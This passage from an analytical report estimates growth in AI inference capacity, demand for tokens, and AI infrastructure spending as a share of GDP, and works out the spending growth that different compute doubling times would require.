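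The links between chips also have a large effect. GB300 racks and B300 servers contain the same generation of chip, but a rack closely connects 72 chips and a server only eight. On the index, the rack has about 1.9 times the server's capacity per chip.

Li applied this index to Epoch's sales data to get the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run agents, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, explains most of the gap between that figure and the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's 8-bit compute but about 73% of its capacity to run agents.

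Li's 4.6-fold growth is also faster than the 3.4-fold in Epoch AI's May estimate, probably largely because the two treat the cache differently. Computing speed is the limit when nothing is cached, because a long input then takes so much computation, but when nearly everything is cached the limit is memory, the part of the newest chips that has improved most.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two cases, because servers run out of room and discard caches they later need. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this with more than 5,000 recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. When the server kept its caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold on the same chips. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but the result suggests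 that an index that assumes a full cache will overstate what many real systems can do.

The index also leaves out software quality. In a test with Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, GB300s achieved about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be the same. But if programmers have had less time to tune software for Blackwell than for older chips, usable capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

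No single workload can represent all inference. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' tasks differ substantially in how much computation they need relative to memory size and bandwidth. For short questions with little history, 8-bit compute may still be the better guide to how many tokens a chip can serve.

Growth in the index will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the growth of the whole stock should fall towards that rate. At that rate, newly sold agent capacity doubles every seven months, compared with nine months for newly sold compute. Much of the difference comes from the move from the H200 to the GB300, which multiplies capacity per chip by eight. The next step, to Nvidia's VR200, multiplies it by about 2.2.

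### Demand for tokens

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the technology publication Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. Epoch AI reports that both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply. It concludes that a shortage of inference capacity is near or has already begun.

The comparison with supply depends on whether these totals include input tokens, and Epoch AI thinks Google's very likely does. Epoch compares the 5 billion tokens a second with its estimates of how many output tokens the chips could generate, and finds that the GB200s and GB300s could serve all of it with short or medium inputs. If the 5 billion also includes input tokens, the chips had far more spare capacity. They could process about 180 billion input and output tokens a second with 8,000-token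 inputs, and about 65 billion with 128,000-token inputs, so the whole world's traffic would have used 3% to 8% of their capacity.

At tenfold growth in demand and 3.4-fold growth in supply, that spare capacity would last two to three years. Under less generous assumptions, where half of the chips are used for research and training and every request goes to a model that needs as much compute as GPT-5.5, the same traffic takes up roughly 20% to 60% of capacity, and demand catches up within about six to eighteen months. The date of a shortage therefore depends heavily on which models people use, which can't be seen from token totals.

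Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens software engineers everywhere would need if they used AI as heavily as those at the most enthusiastic companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily matched those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

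The top of that range is eight times what the chips could produce with 128,000-token inputs, but the demand and supply estimates use different assumptions. To convert spending into tokens, Epoch AI assumes 25,000-token inputs, and longer inputs would mean fewer output tokens for the same money. If the supply estimate also used 25,000-token inputs, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, more than the highest demand figure. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers pay the discounted price for cached text on 80% of their input, while its supply estimate includes no caching. Finally, Apple's $300 is a limit, and average spending may be much lower.

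The tenfold growth rate has its own problems, because longer inputs raise the token count even when people make no more requests. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average input grew roughly fourfold and a single agent request used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Much of an agent's input is also cached text, which takes far less computation than new text.

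More importantly, these figures count only the tokens that providers served. The stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025, so providers must have found other ways to serve ten times as many tokens. They could have used smaller models, cached more input, improved their software or moved chips from research to customers. Forecasting a shortage requires knowing how much people would have used at a fixed price and model size, and the growth in tokens served doesn't measure that.

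Some internal users have increased their consumption even faster. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, but the rate almost certainly won't last that long. These researchers work for the company that supplies the tokens, so their use is weak evidence of what other people would pay for.

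Prices are better evidence of scarcity. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though buyers were adding chips faster than ever. Anthropic, whose revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, cut some users' quotas at busy times and offered incentives to work at quieter times. Capacity was clearly tight for some buyers, whether or not it was tight worldwide.

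### More output from the same chips

Developers can also get more useful work from each chip by improving how it is used. In one recent round of the MLPerf benchmark, software improvements doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, each suited to its stage. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that this makes better use of the chips' computation and memory without changing their rated speeds.

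Better models have an even larger effect. A small new model can often match a large one from a year or two earlier with much less computation per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI has measured declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, but better hardware can explain only a small part of even a ninefold annual decline, since chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year.

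The number of tasks AI can do at today's quality can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips. The chips may still stay busy, because cheaper tokens make new uses affordable and many users move to the strongest model available instead of paying less for last year's performance.

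## AI infrastructure as a share of GDP

How much compute developers can add each year depends on how much money goes into chips and data centers. Published figures for that spending in 2026 range from 0.8% to about 3% of US GDP, mostly because they define it differently. Some cover only investment inside the United States, while others count what American companies, or all companies, spend worldwide as a share of US GDP.

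### What the large technology companies spend

The most widely quoted measure divides the hyperscalers' capex by US GDP. It is easy to calculate because the companies report their spending every quarter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the largest US technology companies' spending on compute at about $670 billion for the year, or about 2% of US GDP. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up forecasts for the five hyperscalers to get $755 billion, or 2.4%, up from 0.6% in 2022.

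Spending has risen so quickly during 2026 that a full-year figure understates the current rate. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were together spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter. That is roughly 3% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion.

This ratio has errors in both directions as a measure of AI investment. Capex includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But hyperscaler capex also leaves out many of the data centers that hyperscalers lease, as well as those that smaller companies build for themselves. Wachter and Wachter count $38 billion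 of spending in 2025 by xAI and four specialist cloud companies, a tenth of what the five hyperscalers spent.

The largest problem is geography. The hyperscalers build all over the world, so the ratio compares global spending with one country's output.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for all of this. It starts from analysts' forecast of $794 billion in hyperscaler capex and subtracts what the same companies spent in 2022, because it attributes nearly all of the increase since then to AI. With Wachter and Wachter's figure of $155 billion for 2022, the difference is about $640 billion. Goldman then adds AI-related spending by other public companies, important private ones and companies outside the US, which brings the world total to about $1 trillion. It leaves out leases where it can, to avoid counting the same servers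 twice. It uses the locations of announced projects to estimate that companies spend $581 billion of the total in the US.

By this estimate, the $794 billion forecast is about $200 billion too low for the world and too high for the US. The US portion is 1.8% of US GDP. The world total of $1 trillion is 0.9% of world GDP but 3.1% of US GDP, which is why AI can seem to take up either 1% or 3% of "the economy". Goldman's method assumes that the hyperscalers' ordinary spending has stayed at its 2022 level, so if Amazon has built more warehouses since then, the AI total includes some of their cost.

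### What companies invest inside the United States

Another approach uses official statistics, which cover investment within the country regardless of who makes it. The national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to infer AI investment from broader categories. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, adds together three components.

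The largest component is computers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, publishes private investment in "computers and peripheral equipment", which includes both AI servers and office laptops. Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in this category's share of GDP to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. The second component is data center construction, which the Census Bureau reports. The third is networking equipment. The official category for it also contains a lot of ordinary telecoms equipment, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate. It estimates the world market for data center switches from the revenue and market share of Arista, a switch maker, and assumes that 70% of that market is in the US. It adds a separate estimate for InfiniBand, Nvidia's networking system.

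Published data give roughly the same result. FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026), a table of the BEA's series, puts computer investment at an annual rate of $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It averaged $160 billion in 2022, or 0.63% of GDP, and the same share of a $32 trillion economy would be about $200 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) implies a construction spending rate of about $56 billion at the start of the year.

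| Component, early 2026 | Calculation | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers above trend | $384 billion − $200 billion | $184 billion |
| Data center construction | $105.2 billion in October − $49.7 billion rise since January | $56 billion |
| Data center switches, without InfiniBand | $36 billion × 70% | $25 billion |
| Total | | $265 billion |

That total is 0.8% of GDP, the same as Juniewicz's figure for AI. All computing infrastructure, including the ordinary computers below the trend line, was about 1.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022.

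The trend line is the weakest part of this method. The excess over the trend understates AI investment if companies have cut spending on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if they would have bought more ordinary computers than the trend predicts even without AI. Epoch AI notes that computer investment since mid-2023 has closely tracked both GPU imports and Nvidia's revenue from US customers, which suggests that the excess is mostly AI. But Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable further from the years used to draw the trend.

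Investment has grown considerably since the first quarter. By October, data center construction alone had almost doubled, to $105 billion a year. Klein finds that computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings together came to 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Klein's measure includes all telecoms equipment, so its level isn't comparable with Epoch's 1.5% figure for AI. The increase over the earlier average, about 1.2% of GDP, is a better comparison.

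That is still well below Goldman's 1.8%, even though Goldman's figure covers the whole year and Klein's covers a later and busier quarter. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports Goldman's argument that official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors, which may be one reason for the gap. But Goldman also checked its estimate against company profits and official data, and both checks gave just under $600 billion. The gap therefore probably also depends on which categories each estimate includes, as well as on whether it uses company accounts or official statistics.

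The table compares the measures. Dollar amounts marked "about" are the published share multiplied by a GDP of $32 trillion, and shares marked "about" are the published dollar amount divided by the same GDP.

| Measure | Spending per year | Where | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, Q1 2026 (Juniewicz) | about $260 billion | US | US GDP | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure, Q1 2026 (Juniewicz) | about $480 billion | US | US GDP | 1.5% |
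| Computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings, Q3 2026 (Klein) | about $800 billion | US | US GDP | 2.5% |
| AI investment, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | $581 billion | US | US GDP | 1.8% |
| Largest technology companies, 2026 (Carnegie Endowment) | $670 billion | World | US GDP | about 2% |
| Five companies' capex, 2026 (Wachter and Wachter) | $755 billion | World | US GDP | 2.4% |
| Six companies' capex, Q3 2026 (Klein) | $1 trillion | World | US GDP | about 3% |
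| AI investment, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | $1 trillion | World | World GDP | 0.9% |
| The same $1 trillion | $1 trillion | World | US GDP | about 3% |

Estimates that include software are higher still. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts combined spending on data centers, computers and software at about 3.5% of US GDP, with software alone accounting for more than $750 billion a year. Most of that software spending would probably have happened without the AI boom, since Klein finds that software investment has kept growing at the same pace as before ChatGPT.

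These shares measure spending, and a dollar doesn't always buy more computing than it did the year before. Computer prices fell for decades but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Part of the recent increase in the share of GDP therefore reflects higher equipment prices.

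### Why imported chips add little to GDP growth

AI's share of GDP is often confused with its contribution to GDP *growth*. The share measures how large the spending is. The contribution measures how many percentage points the *change* in spending adds to the growth rate. Roughly:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous year × growth in spending

In the BEA series, computer investment averaged $179 billion in 2024, or 0.61% of GDP, and rose 51% in 2025, to $271 billion. That increase added about 0.3 percentage points (0.61 × 0.51) to GDP growth, before any adjustment for prices or imports. If companies had spent $271 billion again in 2026, computers would have remained close to 0.9% of GDP but contributed nothing to growth. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* seems to confuse share of GDP with share of growth when it reports that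 AI-related spending accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP, because an estimate that large makes sense only as a share of growth.

Imports complicate the contribution further. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from what people buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a US cloud company buys a $4 million rack of AI chips assembled in Mexico, investment and imports each rise by $4 million, and GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the US produced the rack. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP only to remove foreign production they have already counted elsewhere, in this case under investment. If the company also pays American builders $1 million for the hall around the rack, that money adds to GDP.

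This greatly affects estimates for 2025. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of the year, according to a summary by Peerlabs (2026). Information technology added 0.81 points in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom. Growth averaged about 2.5% over those three quarters, so AI would have accounted for almost two-fifths of it. But the 0.97 points is a gross figure, which doesn't subtract imports.

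In January 2026, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga subtracted them in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. This lowered the contribution of information technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. The paper puts the average at around 20% of GDP growth, although its quarterly figures come to about 15%. Both shares are far below the figure that attracted the most attention at the time, economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025.

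The net effect of AI spending on growth has continued to vary from quarter to quarter. Soto and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2026 it added 0.73 percentage points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They count only part of the imports because some imported computers go to consumers and are not included in business investment.

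In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to U.S. growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The economy grew at a revised annual rate of 4.3% that quarter (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026), so other spending must account for nearly all of the growth. But Econbrowser's calculation leaves out data center construction, which is mostly domestic.

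Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* draws a stronger conclusion from the same quarter, that AI investment is holding the US economy back. It cites analysts who estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, but it doesn't count the investment that the same equipment added.

Official figures would understate both AI investment and growth if statisticians misclassified imported hardware. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the figures may count some AI servers, which are long-lived equipment, as parts used up in production. The imports would then be subtracted from GDP with no investment to offset them. The figures may also miss some of the profit that American designers such as Nvidia earn on chips made abroad.

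Investment is only part of AI's effect on GDP, because data centers sell services once they are built. Carpinelli and colleagues measured output by industry instead of by spending, and found that technology industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth in the first two quarters of 2025, about 40% of the total.

AI infrastructure spending as a share of GDP is a better guide to how far spending can rise than its contribution to GDP growth, because an American company that buys a $4 million foreign server has to pay the full amount even if GDP doesn't change. But the share doesn't measure how much of America's productive capacity goes into AI, because factories in other countries make most of the hardware.

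### Earlier investment booms

The BEA's computer investment series goes back to 1959, so we can compare current spending with the dot-com boom using the same definition. At the dot-com peak in late 2000, US companies were investing about $105 billion a year in computers, or 1.0% of a GDP of roughly $10 trillion. In the second quarter of 2026, they were investing $406 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP. After the 2000 peak, computer investment fell 28% in just over two years and did not return to its old dollar level until 2012.

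In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports that telecoms investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and housing investment at 6.6% in 2005. Wachter and Wachter put the telecoms peak at about 1.5%. Slok compares his figures with hyperscaler capex, which was 1.4% of GDP in 2025 but includes data centers abroad. Klein's measure is a better match for housing because it covers only investment inside the US.

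Americans buy houses and computers in ordinary years too, so the rise in the share is as informative as its level.

| Boom | Share of US GDP | Rise in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, 2000 (Slok) | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| Housing, 2005 (Slok) | 6.6% | 2.2 points |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings, Q3 2026 (Klein) | 2.5% | 1.2 points |

By this measure, the AI boom is already three times the size of the telecoms boom and a little over half the size of the housing boom. It has also been faster. If nearly all of the 1.2-point rise came after the end of 2024, as Klein's account suggests, the share has been rising by about 0.7 points a year, compared with 0.5 points a year for housing at its fastest.

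Estimates for the 19th century vary too widely to be much help. Mint's *AI capex projected at 3.6% of US GDP* gives 2.2% of GDP for the railroad boom, while the venture investor Tunguz gives a peak of 6.0% around 1870. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average over several years with a single peak year, and official GDP statistics don't go back that far. Electrification estimates are only loose bounds. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that AI investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032 and finds that this would exceed the canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. Goldman Sachs puts the peaks of earlier buildouts of general-purpose technologies at 2% to 5% of GDP.

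These comparisons are good evidence against a hard limit on AI investment near its current share of GDP. The US economy put 6.6% of GDP into housing without running out of builders or savings, and domestic AI investment is well below that on every measure in the table of shares. Tunguz estimates that the government spent 37.8% of GDP on the Second World War in 1944, but it could tax, ration and direct factories, which technology companies can't do.

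The peaks of past booms are much weaker evidence of where the ceiling is. A boom peaks when investors stop, which may have little to do with what the economy could afford. The telecoms boom ended at 1.2% of GDP, and five years later the same economy was spending more than five times that share on housing. Builders could also put up houses in thousands of places using mostly local labor and materials, whereas AI depends on a small number of chip factories, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, whose capacity has no particular connection to US GDP.

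Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than houses and railroads. When housing investment fell after 2005, the houses already built remained. AI chips need replacing every few years, so even keeping the stock constant takes continued spending, and a given share of GDP leaves behind less lasting capital than it did in earlier booms.

Comparing AI spending with US private investment may give a better sense of its scale. US private fixed investment is about $5.5 trillion a year, or 17% of GDP. According to Wachter and Wachter, the five hyperscalers' worldwide capex is equivalent to 13.7% of that total in 2026, up from 3.3% in 2022. As that percentage rises, AI increasingly has to displace other investment, unless Americans save more or foreigners lend more. Some displacement may have begun, since The National Memo reports that investment in structures other than data centers has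 been falling since the start of 2025.

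## How much spending each doubling time requires

Buyers can add more AI compute than they did the year before by spending more on chips or by getting more compute for each dollar. The two factors multiply:

growth in new capacity = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance

*Price-performance* is the computing performance that one dollar of chip spending buys. If spending doubles and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, buyers add three times as much compute. The equation is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its two factors, spending and price-performance. Both have to use the same kind of dollars, either adjusted for inflation or not.

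### How fast price-performance has improved

Epoch AI measured price-performance for each quarter from 2023 through 2025. It added up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter, across 24 chip models, and divided the total by what buyers paid for them. Each chip model therefore counts in proportion to how much buyers spent on it.

A line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 values gives growth of 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. In current dollars, the growth is 45% a year.

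Price-performance improved unevenly. Until mid-2024, it rose only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100, and Epoch assumes that chip's price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Growth sped up when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. At 2025 prices, the GB200 delivered about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 about 2.3 times as much. As Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later, average price-performance nearly doubled.

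In the last quarter of 2025, price-performance rose by less than 3%. Buyers had almost stopped buying H100s by then, so there was little left to gain from switching away from them. The next jump probably depends on Rubin. Until Rubin chips make up a large share of sales, growth in compute has to come mostly from higher spending.

An average over three years that contain one big change of chip generation could easily be too high or too low, but a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Epoch AI finds that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years.

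The rate is probably too high for compute measured in H100e, though. The study rates a chip by its peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. In its table, a GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than a GB200, although it costs more and has the same 8-bit speed. The advantage comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e doesn't measure. If the two chips count equally, the same data give growth of about 40% a year after inflation, or 37% in current dollars, roughly halfway between the study's 45% and the historical 30% that Epoch AI uses elsewhere.

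Measured price-performance also depends on which companies design the chips. Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's much larger profit margin. On this basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought almost six times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's H100. If Google and Amazon supply a larger share of the world's chips, measured price-performance will rise even if no chip improves. Some of that gain would disappear if they sold the chips to outside customers at a markup.

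### Money in 2024, better chips in 2025

Yearly totals from the study's spending table, in constant 2025 dollars, let us split the growth in compute between the two factors.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in price-performance | | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Growth in compute sold | | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

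Compute sold more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Spending accounted for 85% of the growth in 2024 and a little over 40% in 2025. These shares are based on logarithms, which are the fairest way to divide growth among factors that multiply.

If GB200s and GB300s are counted equally, compute sold grew 2.7-fold in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate in H100 equivalents. On that basis, price-performance rose about 1.7-fold, and higher spending and better price-performance contributed about equally to the growth.

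The growth in 2025 therefore owed a lot to timing, because Blackwell arrived just as spending growth slowed. If price-performance had improved only as much in 2025 as in 2024, compute sold would have doubled instead of almost tripling.

Spending has sped up again in 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects the capex of nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to rise 106% this year, to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. At the average rate of improvement in price-performance, that increase would triple the compute sold. This is faster than the trend Epoch AI published in October, which was 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

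Part of the difference is that companies are paying more for the same equipment. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce attributes some of the rise in spending to higher component costs, which raise the average price of an AI server rack. Companies are also buying earlier. Bug.hr's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* (2026) reports an estimate by Morgan Stanley's analysts that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invest in 2026 will only take effect in 2027 or later, because they are buying land, power equipment and memory in advance. For Google, the estimate is about 10%. Some of this year's capital spending should therefore add compute next year.

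### A separate estimate for the United States

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate American spending on AI compute from the electricity that AI data centers use, rather than from chip sales. They work out how many hours of computing that electricity supports, using the power ratings of different chips and the share of each type in known clusters. They then multiply the hours by the rental price of each type of chip.

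By this method, US spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year. The compute grew about 213% a year, from 1.1 million to 10.7 million H100e. Dividing the 3.13-fold annual growth in compute by the 2.44-fold annual growth in spending shows that price-performance improved by only 28% a year.

Most of the difference between these results and Epoch's comes from what the two studies count. Epoch counts the chips companies buy in a year, while Korinek and McKelvey count the rental value of all chips running in a year, including those bought earlier. In Epoch's table, annual purchases grew 1.6-fold in 2025, but total purchases since the start of 2023 grew 2.2-fold, from $159 billion to $355 billion, which is much closer to Korinek and McKelvey's 2.4-fold.

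The same distinction explains why their price-performance rises slowly and steadily. A new generation of chips can make up most of sales within a year, but it takes longer to make up most of the stock. They also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant over time, so their estimate of price-performance can improve only when newer chips make up a larger share of the total.

Korinek and McKelvey checked their electricity-based method against a worldwide estimate based on Epoch's sales data, in which spending grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. They consider the two consistent after allowing for geography. This supports the overall size of the growth, but the methods aren't fully independent, because theirs also relies on Epoch's data about chips and clusters.

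Purchases are the right measure of how much companies have to invest. Rental value is better for estimating what it costs to use AI compute in a given year.

### The spending growth behind each doubling time

Rearranging the identity gives the growth in spending that a given doubling time requires:

growth in chip spending = growth in new capacity ÷ growth in price-performance

The table uses current dollars and three rates of improvement in price-performance: Epoch's 45%, the 37% that results from counting only 8-bit speed, and the historical 30%.

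| Doubling time of new capacity | Growth in new capacity | Spending growth needed at 45% | At 37% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 12 months | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 22 months | 1.45-fold | none | 1.06-fold | 1.1-fold |

The nine-month row is close to companies' actual spending growth. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hyperscalers had been raising capex by a fairly steady 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.45 gives about 2.5-fold growth a year, the same as the October trend.

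If compute doubles every seven months instead of every nine, the required growth in chip spending rises from about 70% a year to about 130%. Spending would then have to double every 10 months instead of every 15.

A single company can grow faster than this without a matching rise in the world's spending if it takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. For the total to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.8-fold a year, even at the 45% rate.

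### Spending as a share of world output

Total AI capex in 2026 is about $1 trillion. The next table projects it forward at the growth rates each doubling time requires, which are 2.3-fold a year for seven months and 1.7-fold a year for nine months. World output comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which gives figures at market exchange rates for 2026, 2027 and 2031. The output figures for 2028 to 2030 assume a constant growth rate between 2027 and 2031.

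| Year | World output | Capex, 7-month doubling | Share of output | Capex, 9-month doubling | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $126 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $132 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2028 | $138 trillion | $5.3 trillion | 3.8% | $2.9 trillion | 2.1% |
| 2029 | $145 trillion | $12 trillion | 8.4% | $4.9 trillion | 3.4% |
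| 2030 | $151 trillion | $28 trillion | 18% | $8.4 trillion | 5.5% |

A seven-month doubling time would require $28 trillion a year in 2030, nearly 90% of what the whole US economy produces today. The world would be spending about the same share of its output on AI infrastructure as the US now spends on all private fixed investment, including houses, factories and machines. It's hard to see how that could happen by 2030 unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster, in which case the IMF's output figures would be too low.

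The nine-month path is less extreme, but measuring it as a share of world output understates how difficult it would be, because much of the spending is concentrated in the US. Goldman Sachs estimates that 58% of this year's AI investment is there. If that share held, the US would receive $4.9 trillion of AI investment in 2030. With nominal growth of 4.5% a year, that would be about 13% of US GDP, twice the share housing reached at its 2005 peak. On the same assumptions, AI investment would pass that peak share in 2029, or in 2028 on the seven-month path.

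Both paths are more expensive if the price-performance of chips improves more slowly. If it improves by 30% a year instead of 45%, capex in 2030 is about 27% of world output for a seven-month doubling time and 9% for a nine-month one.

The starting amount matters much less. Beginning at $765 billion instead of $1 trillion delays the nine-month path by about six months and the seven-month path by about four.

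All these projections assume that chips keep a constant share of capex. The identity applies only to chip spending, and Epoch AI notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings. If those costs grow faster than chip spending, total capex has to rise faster than it does in the table.

A Goldman Sachs Global Institute scenario in *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) divides spending on AI infrastructure into compute (including server costs), data centers and power. Compute's share rises only slightly, from 65% in 2026 to 69% in 2031, partly because the scenario assumes that companies will increasingly reuse existing data center space.

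Their scenario also assumes that a new data center costs $15 million per megawatt of electrical capacity. They report estimates of up to $20 million for the newest designs and about $10 million for traditional cloud facilities. At $19 million, total spending in 2026 would be 8% higher and compute's share would fall to 60%. That increase is small compared with a year of 70% growth, and higher construction costs would matter much only if they kept rising every year.

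### If spending stops growing

Suppose companies keep spending as much on chips each year as they did in 2025, and price-performance keeps improving by 45% a year. Buyers added about 13 million H100e in 2025, bringing the stock to 20 million.

| Year | New capacity (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 19 | 39 | 2.0-fold |
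| 2027 | 28 | 67 | 1.7-fold |
| 2028 | 41 | 108 | 1.6-fold |

If annual spending stayed flat, the stock would still double in the first year and grow more than fivefold in three years. Its growth would gradually slow towards 1.45-fold a year. With improvement of 30% a year, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

Spending has risen a great deal since 2025, but a freeze that starts later produces nearly the same pattern. If 33 million H100e of new capacity in 2026 brings the stock to 53 million, and chip spending then stays flat, the stock grows 1.9-fold in 2027, 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029.

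Replacing old chips would take little of a flat budget. If price-performance improves by 45% a year, compute that costs $100 today will cost about $16 in five years. At that rate, companies could cut chip spending by 31% a year and still add the same amount of compute each year.

A freeze would still be a large slowdown. In the table, the stock reaches 108 million H100e at the end of 2028, whereas it would reach about 345 million if sales grew 2.5-fold a year.

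Spending and price-performance affect each other, although the identity treats them as separate. During a boom, buyers compete for scarce parts and prices rise, as they have in 2026. If spending stopped growing, Nvidia would probably have to accept lower margins. Lee and Greenbaum put its gross margin on data center chips at about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. At a margin of 50%, the same chip would sell for $50, and each dollar would buy twice as much compute. This one-time gain would soften the start of a slowdown.

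### What forecasters expect

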